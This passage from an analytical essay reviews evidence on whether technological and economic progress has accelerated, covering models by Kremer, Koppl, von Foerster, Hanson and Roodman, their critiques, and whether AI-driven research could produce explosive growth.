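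The jump came from a new source of energy, the nucleus of the atom, so nobody could have predicted it from even a perfect record of gunpowder and dynamite. It was a jump in only one respect, since the first atomic bombs were very expensive and could not be used for ordinary work such as clearing a field. Grace's next most interesting case is a much smaller jump. In 1986, physicists discovered a new class of superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, which worked at higher temperatures than anyone had thought possible. She estimates that this jump equalled about 150 years of progress at the earlier rate.

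Grace searched specifically for jumps, so her cases can't show how common jumps are, and she calls them historical exceptions. But the cases do show that a jump can follow a long, steady trend.

### Is technology getting more complex?

Vaesen and Houkes (2017), in *Complexity and technological evolution*, found too little evidence to decide whether technology becomes more complex over the generations. It is therefore unclear whether complexity would be a better measure of progress across the whole of technology, even though a phone has many more parts than a hand-axe.

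One difficulty is that complexity has many meanings. Vaesen and Houkes list nine definitions, based on, for example, the number of parts in a tool, the number of tools in a toolkit, or how hard a skill is to learn. The same object can be complex by one definition and simple by another. An automatic gearbox has more parts than a manual one but is easier to use. A one-piece wooden spear is fairly easy to make, but using it well takes great skill and a good knowledge of the prey.

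A fair test would also need a representative sample of technologies and their ancestors. Biologists can sample from every large branch of the tree of life, but nobody has drawn up a comparable tree of technology. Writers on the subject tend to pick examples such as smartphones and space shuttles, which are bound to look more complex than what came before. The few datasets that Vaesen and Houkes found did not represent technology as a whole, and gave conflicting results on whether complexity had increased.

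Even a clear rise in complexity would not show that the rise was getting faster. Paige and Perreault's later count of toolmaking steps also cannot settle whether technology as a whole sped up, because it covers only stone tools.

### Signs of a slowdown

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, thinks progress has slowed. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that American life changed more between 1870 and 1970 than it has since. In 1870 few homes had running water and none had electric light. By 1970 nearly all had both, and most also had a refrigerator, a telephone and a car. Someone today could live in a house from 1970 without much trouble, apart from having no internet.

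Gordon relies mainly on growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that remains after accounting for growth in labour and capital. Economists often use it as a rough measure of innovation. By his figures, US total factor productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1920 and 1970 and by about 0.6% a year between 1970 and 1994. Growth then rose to about 1% a year for a decade, as companies adopted computers and the internet, before falling to 0.4% between 2004 and 2014. These figures cover only one country and miss most of the value of free services such as search engines. Gordon replies that they also missed much of the value of earlier inventions, such as the clean water that kept children alive.

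Such figures are very hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's schedule of 100 years of progress by 2025. By the same measure, he put the whole twentieth century at only about 25 years of progress. If he was right, people have seen four times as much progress since 2000 as in the entire previous century, which began without aeroplanes and ended with the World Wide Web. CITP's *How Much Progress?*, a post on a Princeton University blog, calls his claim of 20,000 years of progress this century "wildly wrong" on simple arithmetic.

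The physicist Jonathan Huebner dates the slowdown much earlier, with innovation peaking in 1873 or 1916, depending on the measure. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* treats this claim as no more believable than Kurzweil's. Huebner counts inventions per person, so his rate can fall while the number of inventions each year rises. He also relies partly on a list of notable inventions, which has the same weaknesses as any other such list.

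Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk looked for a slowdown in research itself, in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023). They call a paper disruptive if researchers who cite it no longer cite the older work it was based on. They score a paper by averaging the values they give to papers published in the next five years. A later paper gets plus one if it cites the original but none of its references, minus one if it cites both, and zero if it cites only the references.

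"Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time" scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents for disruptiveness. Among papers, the average score fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010. But the number of highly disruptive papers and patents each year stayed about the same, so the average fell largely because researchers published much more ordinary work. Breakthroughs therefore seem to have come at a steady rate, rather than speeding up or collapsing.

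Critics doubt that even the average fell so far. *Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), by Vincent Holst and colleagues, attributes the decline to missing data. If a database lists no references for a paper, later papers can't be recorded as citing those references, so the paper gets a perfect disruption score as soon as anyone cites it. Such gaps are more common in older records, which makes older research look more disruptive. Park, Leahey and Funk replied that the decline remained when they allowed for these papers. Jeffrey Macher and colleagues found a similar fault in the patent data, which left out citations to patents granted before 1976. When they restored those citations, much of the decline disappeared. Gordon's productivity figures are therefore better evidence of a slowdown than the disruption scores.

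### How much of the speed-up is left?

The contrast between the Stone Age and modern times holds despite all these objections. At Namorotukunan, toolmakers left much the same flakes in layers spread over 300,000 years, and fading memory of other inventions can't explain why those surviving tools look alike. Colagè and d'Errico's list has only about one new trait every 32,000 years before farming. If people had actually produced one a century, archaeologists would have missed more than 300 for every one they found.

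The evidence that progress is still speeding up is much weaker. Progress in computing sped up for most of the twentieth century, but most of the technologies researchers have measured improve at a steady percentage rate, and American productivity grew fastest in the middle of that century. There is no good evidence for a smooth curve from stone tools to the present that shoots upwards around 2040. The pace seems to have risen enormously at some point after people began to farm, and then to have stayed roughly level or fallen a little in recent decades.

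Therefore, if the recent trend continues, it won't produce a century of progress in a decade. Something would have to raise the pace again, and the case that AI could do so depends on what raised it before.

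## Why did invention speed up?

The usual explanation for the long rise in the pace of invention is a feedback loop. More people have more ideas, better ideas let them produce more, and the extra output supports more people. Karnofsky describes this loop in *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, and most arguments for a compressed century depend on some version of it.

The loop works because ideas are what economists call nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't stop others from using it. Any number of farmers can use the same design for a plough, whereas a loaf of bread eaten by one farmer can't feed another. Inventing a plough takes no more work for a billion people than for a thousand, so a larger population gets more use out of each invention. It also has more potential inventors.

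### Kremer's model

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer turned the loop into a short mathematical model. It starts with what people can produce on a fixed amount of land:

Y = A × p^a

Y is output, A is the level of technology, p is the number of people, and a is a number below one that allows for crowding. Suppose that a is two-thirds, a value Kremer often uses. Doubling the population then raises output by only 59%, because each person has half as much land to work with. Output per person falls by 21%.

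The next assumption comes from Thomas Malthus, an English economist who wrote around 1800. When people have more than they need to survive, more of their children live, and the population grows until income falls back to subsistence. If a is two-thirds and technology doubles, income per person doubles at first, then returns to its old level once the population is eight times as large. Population therefore grows three times as fast as technology in percentage terms.

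Kremer then assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Twice as many people therefore improve technology twice as fast:

growth rate of A = g × p

Here g is one person's research productivity. In the equation, an invention improves technology by the same percentage whether technology is primitive or advanced. Later models of research do not include this assumption.

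Since population grows in step with technology, and technology grows in proportion to population, the growth rate of population must be proportional to population itself:

growth rate of p = k × p, where k = g / (1 − a)

The easiest way to solve this is to follow 1/p instead of p. Under the equation, 1/p falls by the same amount, k, every year. Anything that falls by a fixed amount each year reaches zero on a definite date, and when 1/p reaches zero, p is infinite. If the population starts at p₀, then after t years it is:

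p = 1 / (1/p₀ − k × t)

This is hyperbolic growth. From historical population figures, Kremer estimated that each extra billion people added about 0.524 percentage points to the yearly growth rate. If p is the population in billions, this means 1/p falls by 0.00524 a year. At 100 million people, 1/p is 10. It takes 954 years to fall to 5, when there are 200 million people, and half as long to fall to 2.5, when there are 400 million. The table compares these doubling times with the real ones, which are interpolated from Kremer's population table, except that the last date comes from United Nations figures.

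| Growth in world population | Time in the model | Time in history |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 million | 950 years | 1,100 years |
| 200 to 400 million | 480 years | 870 years |
| 400 to 800 million | 240 years | 300 years |
| 800 million to 1.6 billion | 120 years | 125 years |
| 1.6 to 3.2 billion | 60 years | 65 years |
| 3.2 to 6.4 billion | 30 years | 40 years |

The match is less impressive than it looks, because Kremer estimated k from the same population figures, and the early ones are partly guesswork. The match is worst in the second row, which covers the centuries when the Mongol conquests reduced China's population from 115 million to 86 million and the Black Death killed about a third of Europe's. Even so, the actual doubling times shrank from more than a thousand years to 65, which could not have happened if the population had grown at a constant percentage rate.

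But technology may have sped up for some other reason, and population may have grown as a result. To test this, Kremer needed places that had different numbers of people and couldn't borrow one another's inventions.

### Five regions that the sea separated

At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the sea and flooded the land bridges between some regions. People in the Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa), the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island, just off Tasmania, then had almost no contact with one another until about 1500. They started with similar technology, but if population was roughly proportional to land area, the larger regions began with more potential inventors and should have advanced faster.

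Kremer found exactly that order. By 1500, people in the Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with the farming, cities and elaborate calendars of the Aztecs and Maya. Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians did too, but they lacked several mainland tools, such as the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles. On Flinders Island, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

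Because the model links technology to population, it also predicts each region's population density. Kremer chose the parameter k to match the Old World's actual density, then used it to calculate the densities of the other regions.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People in 1500 (millions) | People per km² | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
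| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | Under 0.01 | 0 | 0 | |

The model correctly predicts the Old World's huge lead and the near-standstill in Australia and Tasmania. But it predicts less than a sixth of the Americas' actual population, even though Kremer used a low estimate of that population. To fit the Old World, he also needed a value of k more than six times the value he got from world population. He calls his assumptions "heroic" and finds it surprising that so crude a model does this well.

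If population had no effect on technology, the chance of all five regions falling in the predicted order would be 1 in 120. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because there are only five regions and they differ in more than size. For example, a larger landmass also has more wild plants and animals to domesticate, which could have given the Old World a lead even if its people were no more inventive in total.

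### Do small groups lose their tools?

Tasmanians seem to have lost technology as well as gaining it slowly. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a model to explain the loss. In it, everyone in each new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. Copying is hard, so most learners end up less skilled than their teacher, but a lucky or gifted few equal or surpass the teacher. The best of these becomes the next teacher.

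Whether the skill survives depends on how many people try to learn it. Suppose one learner in a hundred does at least as well as the teacher. In a group of 500 learners, the chance that somebody will is more than 99%. In a group of 20, it is only 18%, so the skill usually gets a little worse with each generation. Henrich argued that this happened in Tasmania after the sea separated its few thousand people from the mainland. There are simpler reasons to expect the same pattern. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* points out that larger groups contain more inventors, and that a tool is less likely to disappear if many people know how to make it.

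The anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd looked for the effect on Pacific islands in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*. Islands suit the question because neighbouring groups on a continent swap ideas, which makes it hard to say how many people contribute to one group's tools. Kline and Boyd counted the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools that ten island societies used around the time of early contact with Europeans, and the parts in each tool. A stick for prying clams off a reef had one part, while a baited crab trap had 16. Toolkits ranged from 13 kinds of tool on Malekula, in what is now Vanuatu, to 71 in Hawaii, which had by far the most people. In general, islands with fewer people had fewer and simpler tools.

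Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, criticize both the model and the evidence for it. Tasmanians are known to have stopped making only one kind of object, the bone point, about 4,000 years ago. Bone points were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. Tasmanians kept making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes, which all take more skill. If they had been losing their most difficult skills, they should have stopped making these before bone points.

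The model's result also depends on how people learn. If learners copy their own parents, or do what most people around them do, the advantage of a large group disappears. The philosopher Krist Vaesen and colleagues cite several studies of small societies in which children learned mainly from their parents. The result also depends on what makes a skill difficult. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014), an earlier simulation study, compared groups of 10 and 500 people over a hundred generations. The larger group built up simple skills better, but it lost its consistent advantage when the parts of a skill depended closely on one another, because a small mistake in copying one part spoiled the others and good teachers no longer stood out.

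An experiment with paper planes suggests the same thing. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports that participants could learn from one, two or four earlier participants. Those with more examples had access to better planes, but planes flew further over the generations only when each participant had a single example. The others may have had too much to remember.

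Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that had tested population size against at least one rival explanation. Only two supported population size. One was Kline and Boyd's, whose result Read (2012) disputes in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*. The other was *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, which covers 40 groups of small-scale farmers and herders. Population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of food-getting tools and 39% in the total number of parts. Neither study allowed for specialisation. A village large enough to support a full-time blacksmith will have better metal tools even if group size does nothing to stop people forgetting skills.

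Both of the supporting studies looked at people who produced food, whereas most of the others looked at hunter-gatherers. Among hunter-gatherers, the best predictor of how elaborate tools are is usually the risk of going hungry. *Tool use as adaptation* describes a study of native North American groups in which those with riskier food supplies tended to have more elaborate tools. So population may have started to matter much more once people farmed. Farmers stay in one place and can own more than they can carry, and some of them can specialise. But invention had already sped up tens of thousands of years before farming, during the Upper Palaeolithic transition. People in several parts of the world began to make small, standardised stone tools, better hunting gear, musical instruments and tools of bone and antler. Adam Powell and two colleagues attribute this to growing populations. Vaesen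 and colleagues reply that, according to later genetic estimates, the population was shrinking in Africa and unusually low in Europe at the time. If they are right, something other than the loop caused that earlier speed-up.

### Making new things out of old ones

Invention could speed up even if the number of people never changed, because inventors work with what already exists. Someone had to invent the glider and the petrol engine before the Wright brothers could combine them. This is the starting point of Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, whose authors include the biologist Stuart Kauffman. In their model, people tinker with the goods they have, and each possible combination has a small, fixed chance of yielding something new and useful. If M is the number of different kinds of goods, then in each period:

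increase in M = P × (α₁ × M + α₂ × pairs + α₃ × threes + α₄ × fours)

"Pairs" means the number of pairs that people could choose from the M goods, and likewise for threes and fours. The first term covers improvements to a single good, such as a better axe. P sets how easy invention is overall. The α values are the relative chances of success, which do not rise as people combine more goods.

The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of goods. Ten goods make 45 pairs and 210 sets of four. A hundred goods make 4,950 pairs and nearly four million sets of four.

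Suppose people start with ten kinds of goods and only pairs of them can produce anything new. Each pair has a constant 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so each year.

| Years since the start | Kinds of goods |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 13 |
| 10,000 | 19 |
| 15,000 | 33 |
| 20,000 | About 190 |
| 21,000 | About 2,600 |

In the model, a new kind of good appears about once every 600 years around year 10,000, and somebody living then would have no reason to expect that rate to change. But the last thousand years bring more than ten times as many new goods as the previous 20,000. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019) finds that the number of goods in a related model can explode within a finite time. It calls the things that people could make next, given what they already have, the "adjacent possible", and *Emergence of Autocatalytic Sets in a Simple Model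 of Technological Evolution* (2022) names the whole approach after that phrase.

Koppl and colleagues conclude that the Industrial Revolution needed no special cause. People had been combining things since they first attached stone to wood, about 300,000 years ago, and a takeoff was bound to come eventually. Average world income stayed between about $450 and $700 a year (in 1990 dollars) until the Industrial Revolution, then rose to about $870 by 1870 and $7,600 by 2008. In their account, population growth had offset earlier gains, until goods multiplied too fast for births to keep up.

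The model matches world output since AD 1 reasonably well, but this is weak evidence because some of the parameters were chosen to get a good fit, and the model takes its population figures from history instead of producing them.

Recombination alone also predicts too much invention. People now have far more goods to combine than in 1950, so invention should be accelerating rapidly, yet productivity in the United States has grown more slowly since 1970 than in the fifty years before. One likely reason is that somebody has to try the combinations. The 2,600 goods at the end of the example would make about 1.9 trillion sets of four, or more than 200 for every person alive. Giving each set a fixed chance of success assumes that people eventually try them all. If they can't, the number of inventors limits invention again, as in Kremer's model.

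The two mechanisms can also strengthen each other. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* simulates separate groups that develop their own tools and migrants who bring those tools together. Combining these tools sometimes lets the land support more people, and a larger population can then keep more tools.

### Why Britain, and why around 1800?

Many historians think neither model explains what matters most about the Industrial Revolution. By Kremer's figures, China had about 330 million people in 1800, and all of Europe had 180 million. If more people simply meant more invention, steam-powered factories should have appeared in China first.

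Historians have offered many explanations for why invention sped up in Britain, and some of the best known concern institutions. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that the Glorious Revolution of 1688 made it safer to invest by limiting the power of English kings to seize property or break their promises to lenders. Robert Allen puts more weight on energy. British workers were expensive and coal was cheap, so it paid to invent machines that burned coal to save labour. Newcomen's steam engine wasted so much fuel that it was hardly worth running anywhere except at a coal mine. Joel Mokyr stresses a scientific culture in which scholars across Europe published their findings and criticised one another's, and craftsmen increasingly used the results. Deirdre McCloskey thinks the crucial change was that people began to respect merchants and inventors.

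Kremer's model is compatible with much of this. Ideas spread between countries, so the relevant population is everyone in contact with one another, and the model doesn't predict which country will use an idea first. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which is rich because its people can make good use of inventions from everywhere, not because they invented most of them. He also accepts that institutions can change how inventive each person is. When he leaves out the data after 1960, he finds some sign of a break around 1800, and he thinks it plausible that research productivity rose then.

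Koppl and colleagues give institutions less weight. They agree that rulers who seize other people's goods discourage invention, and count this as a lower value of P. But because the takeoff comes eventually however low P is, they regard its timing and place as largely accidental. In the example with pairs, though, the takeoff would come about 210 years later if bad government made each combination just 1% less likely to succeed, and 21,000 years later if it halved the chance. The model therefore doesn't show that institutions are unimportant, since small differences in them can move the Industrial Revolution by centuries.

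The number of inventors and the stock of things they can combine help explain why people invent so much more now than they did 10,000 years ago, but not why the takeoff began in Britain rather than China. A large increase in the number of researchers may therefore not be enough by itself to cause another takeoff.

### How the loop broke

Under Kremer's equation, a population of more than eight billion should grow by over 4% a year. Actual growth peaked at about 2% in the 1960s and is now below 1%.

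His explanation is that the loop eventually made technology improve faster than population could grow. In the simple version of the model, population catches up with technology at once, so income never rises above subsistence. In reality, families can only grow so fast. Once technology outpaced population, income per person began to rise. At first, higher incomes made the population grow even faster, because fewer children died.

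Then, at higher incomes, people began to have fewer children. Kremer mentions several likely reasons. When wages rise, parents give up more income for the time they spend on children, especially as women's earnings rise, and they spend more on educating each child. Demographers call the shift from high birth and death rates to low ones the demographic transition. It broke the link between output and population, because rising incomes no longer led to more births.

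American productivity figures suggest that technology is no longer speeding up. In the simplest version of Kremer's model, it should be, because the world's population has more than doubled since 1960 even though its growth has slowed. Kremer also discusses a variant by the economist Charles Jones, in which each further percentage gain in technology takes more inventors than the last. Technology can then keep growing at a steady rate only if the number of inventors keeps growing too. In this variant, falling birth rates eventually slow invention unless a larger share of people become researchers.

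In the essay *1960* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that slower population growth stopped the old acceleration, and that AI could restart it by turning money into researchers. A rich country can't easily buy more human researchers, since each takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, but it could buy more computers and run more copies of an AI that does research. More output would pay for more AI researchers, who would have more ideas, which would raise output again.

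This loop has the same mathematical form as Kremer's, with output taking the place of population. Suppose the world always spends the same share of its output on AI researchers, and that the growth rate of technology is proportional to their number. When output doubles, the number of researchers and the growth rate double too, so the next doubling of output takes about half as long.

That result depends on large assumptions. AI would have to do all of a researcher's job, or the remaining human work would limit the pace of research. And if each percentage gain takes many more researchers than the last, as in Jones's variant, doubling their number might not raise the growth rate at all. The historical evidence can't settle either point, because every past inventor was human. Karnofsky, who finds the argument persuasive, writes on Cold Takes that past growth is a reasonable but ambiguous fit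 with the loop. If better data showed that past growth didn't fit, he would still expect explosive growth from AI because of the theory, though with somewhat less confidence.

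## Does economic history predict another acceleration?

Some researchers have tried to forecast the next acceleration from the historical record alone, by fitting a curve to long-run figures for world population or output and extending it. The best-known attempt named an exact date, which passed in November 2026.

### The forecast for Friday 13 November 2026

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster of the University of Illinois and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They collected 24 estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years and found that a simple formula fitted them well:

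population = 179 billion / (years left until late 2026)^0.99

Because the power of 0.99 is so close to one, the population roughly doubles each time the remaining years halve. The formula gives just under two billion people with 100 years left, nearly four billion with 50 left, and an infinite number with none left. The group argued that fruit flies in a bottle compete as they get more crowded, but people can talk to one another, so a larger population gets better at solving its problems. This explanation resembles the loop that Kremer later modelled.

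Von Foerster and his colleagues didn't mean the infinity literally, as TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) pointed out, and the date they predicted, 13 November, was von Foerster's birthday. Demographers were still annoyed. Some objected that a population can't double in less time than a pregnancy takes, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026).

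The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates of the actual population.

| Middle of the year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1993 | 5.6 billion | 5.6 billion |
| 2010 | 11 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 29 billion | 7.9 billion |
| 2026 | 480 billion | 8.3 billion |

For three decades, the actual population kept up with the formula or ran ahead of it. The economist Javier Birchenall found that hyperbolic growth predicted population in the 1960s and 1970s better than conventional projections did, according to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026). The historian Alan MacEachern, in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), says the formula stopped working in about 1993.

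But the trend had broken long before that, when population growth peaked in the 1960s, within a few years of the paper. "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right," the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says of von Foerster in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). By 1993 the formula required growth of 3% a year, and actual growth was about half that. The number of people still matched the formula almost perfectly that year, because very fast growth in the 1960s and 1970s had pushed the population ahead of the prediction, and that lead took decades to disappear.

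Von Foerster's group thought the curve would also have worked well for earlier forecasters, and calculated that Charlemagne, around the year 800, could have used it to predict the date to within 300 years. But Birchenall writes that somebody in 200 BC who extended the trend since the start of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

### Hanson's eras of steady growth

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, divides the history of world output into several eras instead of fitting one curve to it. In his model, output grows exponentially within each era, and growth speeds up when a new way of living takes over. In a version he published in 2000, output doubles every 224,000 years in the foraging era, every 909 years in the farming era and every 6.3 years in the industrial era.

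By these figures, farming made growth about 246 times faster, and industry made it about 144 times faster again. Another speedup of that size would make output double every 9 to 16 days. Hanson noticed that each earlier era had multiplied output by a few hundred before the next one took over. Industry has multiplied it by about a hundred since 1820, so he thought a new era might begin within a century, though he called the evidence weak.

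The inference is weak because it rests on only two transitions. Two cases are too few to establish how much such changes vary, or whether to expect a third. The result also depends heavily on the figure for industry. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of nearly 12% a year, which the world economy has never sustained. In Hanson's fit, the economy is still approaching this rate because industry took over gradually. World output took about 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. Using 19 years instead of 6.3, the same reasoning gives a next doubling time of between four weeks and five months.

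Two years earlier, Hanson (1998) had reached a more cautious conclusion by a different method, modelling how much people invest, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* In his model, people's impatience to consume keeps investment and growth low. As technology creates more projects worth paying for, people save a larger share of their income, and growth can become extremely fast when that share nears a certain limit. He estimated that saving had risen from 13% of the limit in 1750 (based on data from only two countries) to 68% in 1995, a trend that would bring it to the limit around 2150. He doubted that any single technology could make this happen much sooner, because it would have to improve almost every kind of investment at once.

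### Roodman's equation

David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, returned to the single curve but made it more flexible. Roodman, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, studied gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His equation is:

growth rate of y = s × y^B

Here y is gross world product, s is a constant, and B determines how much growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is one, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles, as in Kremer's model and, almost exactly, in von Foerster's formula. For any B above zero, growth is hyperbolic and modeled output reaches infinity at a finite date.

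Roodman's estimate of B, from data since 10,000 BC, is about 0.55. At that value, each doubling of the economy takes about 32% less time than the last. If the latest one took 19 years, the next would take 13, then 9, then 6, and all future doublings, including these three, would take a total of 41 years. Counting from 2019, the economy would become infinite in about 2060.

Roodman's own date is earlier because he fitted the whole series, in which recent growth looks unusually slow. He also added random shocks, because a smooth curve can't represent events like the Black Death or a world war. In his model, a bad century leaves a smaller economy, which then grows more slowly, so one shock can delay all later growth. He simulated thousands of alternative histories this way. Of twenty he plotted starting in 10,000 BC, one took off by 3000 BC, while others still hadn't by AD 5000.

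When David Roodman started the simulations from the actual 2019 economy, the median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years on either side. Tom Davidson, a colleague of his, notes in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives an even chance of growth reaching 30% a year by 2043. Growth of at least 30% a year, about ten times today's rate, is the usual definition of explosive growth.

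In Roodman's model, the chance that output never explodes is one in 10^69. This absurdly low figure assumes that the equation is right, and Roodman found good reasons to doubt it. He fitted the equation to data up to a given date, simulated what should come next, and compared the simulations with actual output. World output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high, even though the data used to fit the model by then included the start of the Industrial Revolution. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model predicts. The smooth version of the curve reaches $500 trillion in 2037 (in 1990 dollars, like all of Roodman's figures), whereas growth of 3% a year from 2019 would bring output to about $125 trillion.

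Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the equation stops working before that point. In the equation, new ideas spread around the world instantly, but real ones take time to adopt. The equation also leaves out natural resources. When he added them to a related model and let production use them up, output shot upwards and then collapsed. He concludes that economic growth is unstable over the long run, and that the future could bring an explosion, a collapse or some of both.

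Roodman still thinks the result shouldn't be dismissed, because a standard model of growth gives a similar one after a small change. Economists have usually kept their models stable by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however much a society spends on research. Roodman lets people invest in technology as they do in factories. In his example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, equipment, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it doubles all four inputs. Doubling labour, equipment and skills would double output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four units. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so in the second generation each input grows by four units instead of one, from two to six. Tripling the inputs raises output ninefold, from 4 units to 36.

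More recent history is evidence against another acceleration. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that income per person in the richest economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, although growth in world output sped up over the previous ten thousand. He thinks both facts make sense if growth used to feed back into population and no longer does. If so, another acceleration depends on whether AI would restore that feedback, which a forecaster can't settle by choosing the longer or the shorter series.

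### Can anyone measure the economy of 5000 BC?

The early part of Roodman's series consists of educated guesses. He gets his figure of $1.6 billion for 10,000 BC by multiplying four million people by $400, the economist Angus Maddison's estimate of what a person needs to survive for a year. The next data point is 5,000 years later. Most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, so output growth before then is mostly population growth.

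Population estimates draw on some evidence, including censuses from ancient China and Rome. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled one of the most widely used sets, admitted that their early numbers were hypothetical but insisted, in a passage Roodman quotes, that they had rarely just made numbers up.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, argued in a 2020 review that such data can't support the idea of a smooth acceleration. If a historian fills a gap of several thousand years by assuming smooth growth, an economist who later fits a smooth curve to the data will find that it fits. Even modern figures can be poor, and Garfinkel recalled that in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%.

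He also took the early data at face value and used population figures up to 1700 to estimate the same power that Roodman calls B. He got a range from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, so the figures are compatible with plain exponential growth but also with a good deal of acceleration. Much of the evidence for a rising growth rate therefore comes from the last three centuries, and a single industrial revolution could explain it.

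Garfinkel thinks it is at least as plausible that growth changed in a few large steps. Farmers, unlike foragers, can clear land, breed better crops and keep draught animals. Industrial societies differ from farming ones in many ways at once, including their use of coal and oil, their schools and their organised research. He cites studies that use radiocarbon dates to track ancient populations. In these studies, population growth seems to surge in different regions when intensive farming begins there. But he acknowledges that other researchers dispute this method, and that "intensive farming" may just be a label for whatever farmers were doing when the population began growing quickly.

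Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that growth must have sped up between the farming and industrial revolutions, even if the data are bad. If the economy grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate would have made it grow about 13,000-fold in the ten thousand years before that. But Kremer's figures show population rising only about 42-fold over that time, from 4 million to 170 million, and no plausible error is big enough to explain the difference.

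This is a clever test, but it depends on the figure for AD 1, as Christiano admitted. If historians have underestimated the size of the economy in that year, growth afterwards was slower than it looks. If the economy only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, for example, a constant rate would imply about hundredfold growth over the previous ten thousand years, which is much closer to the estimates. A large error in the AD 1 figure could therefore account for most of the apparent acceleration.

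Christiano also questioned whether the break was sudden. If industrial societies differed from farming ones in seven separate ways, those changes would normally come at different times and add up to a gradual speed-up. Garfinkel answered that many of the changes arrived within a few centuries, and that historians see causal links between them. In Robert Allen's account of the coal-burning machines, for instance, growing trade had made English workers so expensive. Garfinkel conceded that such accounts are never entirely satisfying.

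Roodman replied that Garfinkel's review mostly argued against a growth rate strictly proportional to output, which means a B of one. His own estimate is only 0.55, and any value above zero sends the curve to infinity. He also complained that few people in this debate state how large the random errors in their model should be. Without that, any curve can be said to fit, because any gap between it and the data can be attributed to random error. Still, he was open to the idea that growth sped up in steps, and admitted that the data might be too poor for elaborate statistics to help.

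But he and Christiano both denied that steps make another acceleration less likely. Hanson's eras lead to an even more extreme forecast than Roodman's curve. If growth sped up by the same factor twice more, output would double every one to three hours. Christiano added that a history full of unexplained jumps gives people less reason to be sure there won't be another. He would allow a significant chance of acceleration during each doubling of output, and a higher chance of stagnation than before because growth has been slowing for decades. He summed up the historical evidence on whether explosive growth is coming as "maybe, maybe not".

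Economic history is good evidence that today's growth rate isn't fixed, since nobody in 1500 had seen an economy double in 19 years. But we can't use it to predict when growth will accelerate again. Von Foerster's group extrapolated population growth from better data than anyone has for ancient output, and the growth rate began to fall within a decade.

### How many doublings make a comparable change?

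Roodman's rough estimates show output rising from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019, a 46,000-fold increase, or about 15.5 doublings. At 30% growth a year, output doubles every 2.6 years, so another 15.5 doublings would take about 41 years.

This count of doublings starts with farming, not stone tools. No output series goes back 3.3 million years to the earliest known tools, but if Hanson's doubling time for foraging held throughout, the time before farming would add nearly 15 doublings.

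| Growth of world output | Time to double | To repeat the growth since farming began | To repeat the growth since the first stone tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 23 years | 360 years | 710 years |
| 10% a year | 7.3 years | 110 years | 220 years |
| 30% a year | 2.6 years | 41 years | 80 years |
| Doubling every two weeks | 14 days | 7 months | 14 months |

Explosive growth could repeat the economic growth of the last 12,000 years within a working lifetime, but repeating the growth since the first stone tools would take most of a century. Repeating that growth in thirty years would require output to double every year. Sustained growth of 10% a year, the lower end of the range Amodei considers possible, would be extraordinary by historical standards but still be far too slow.

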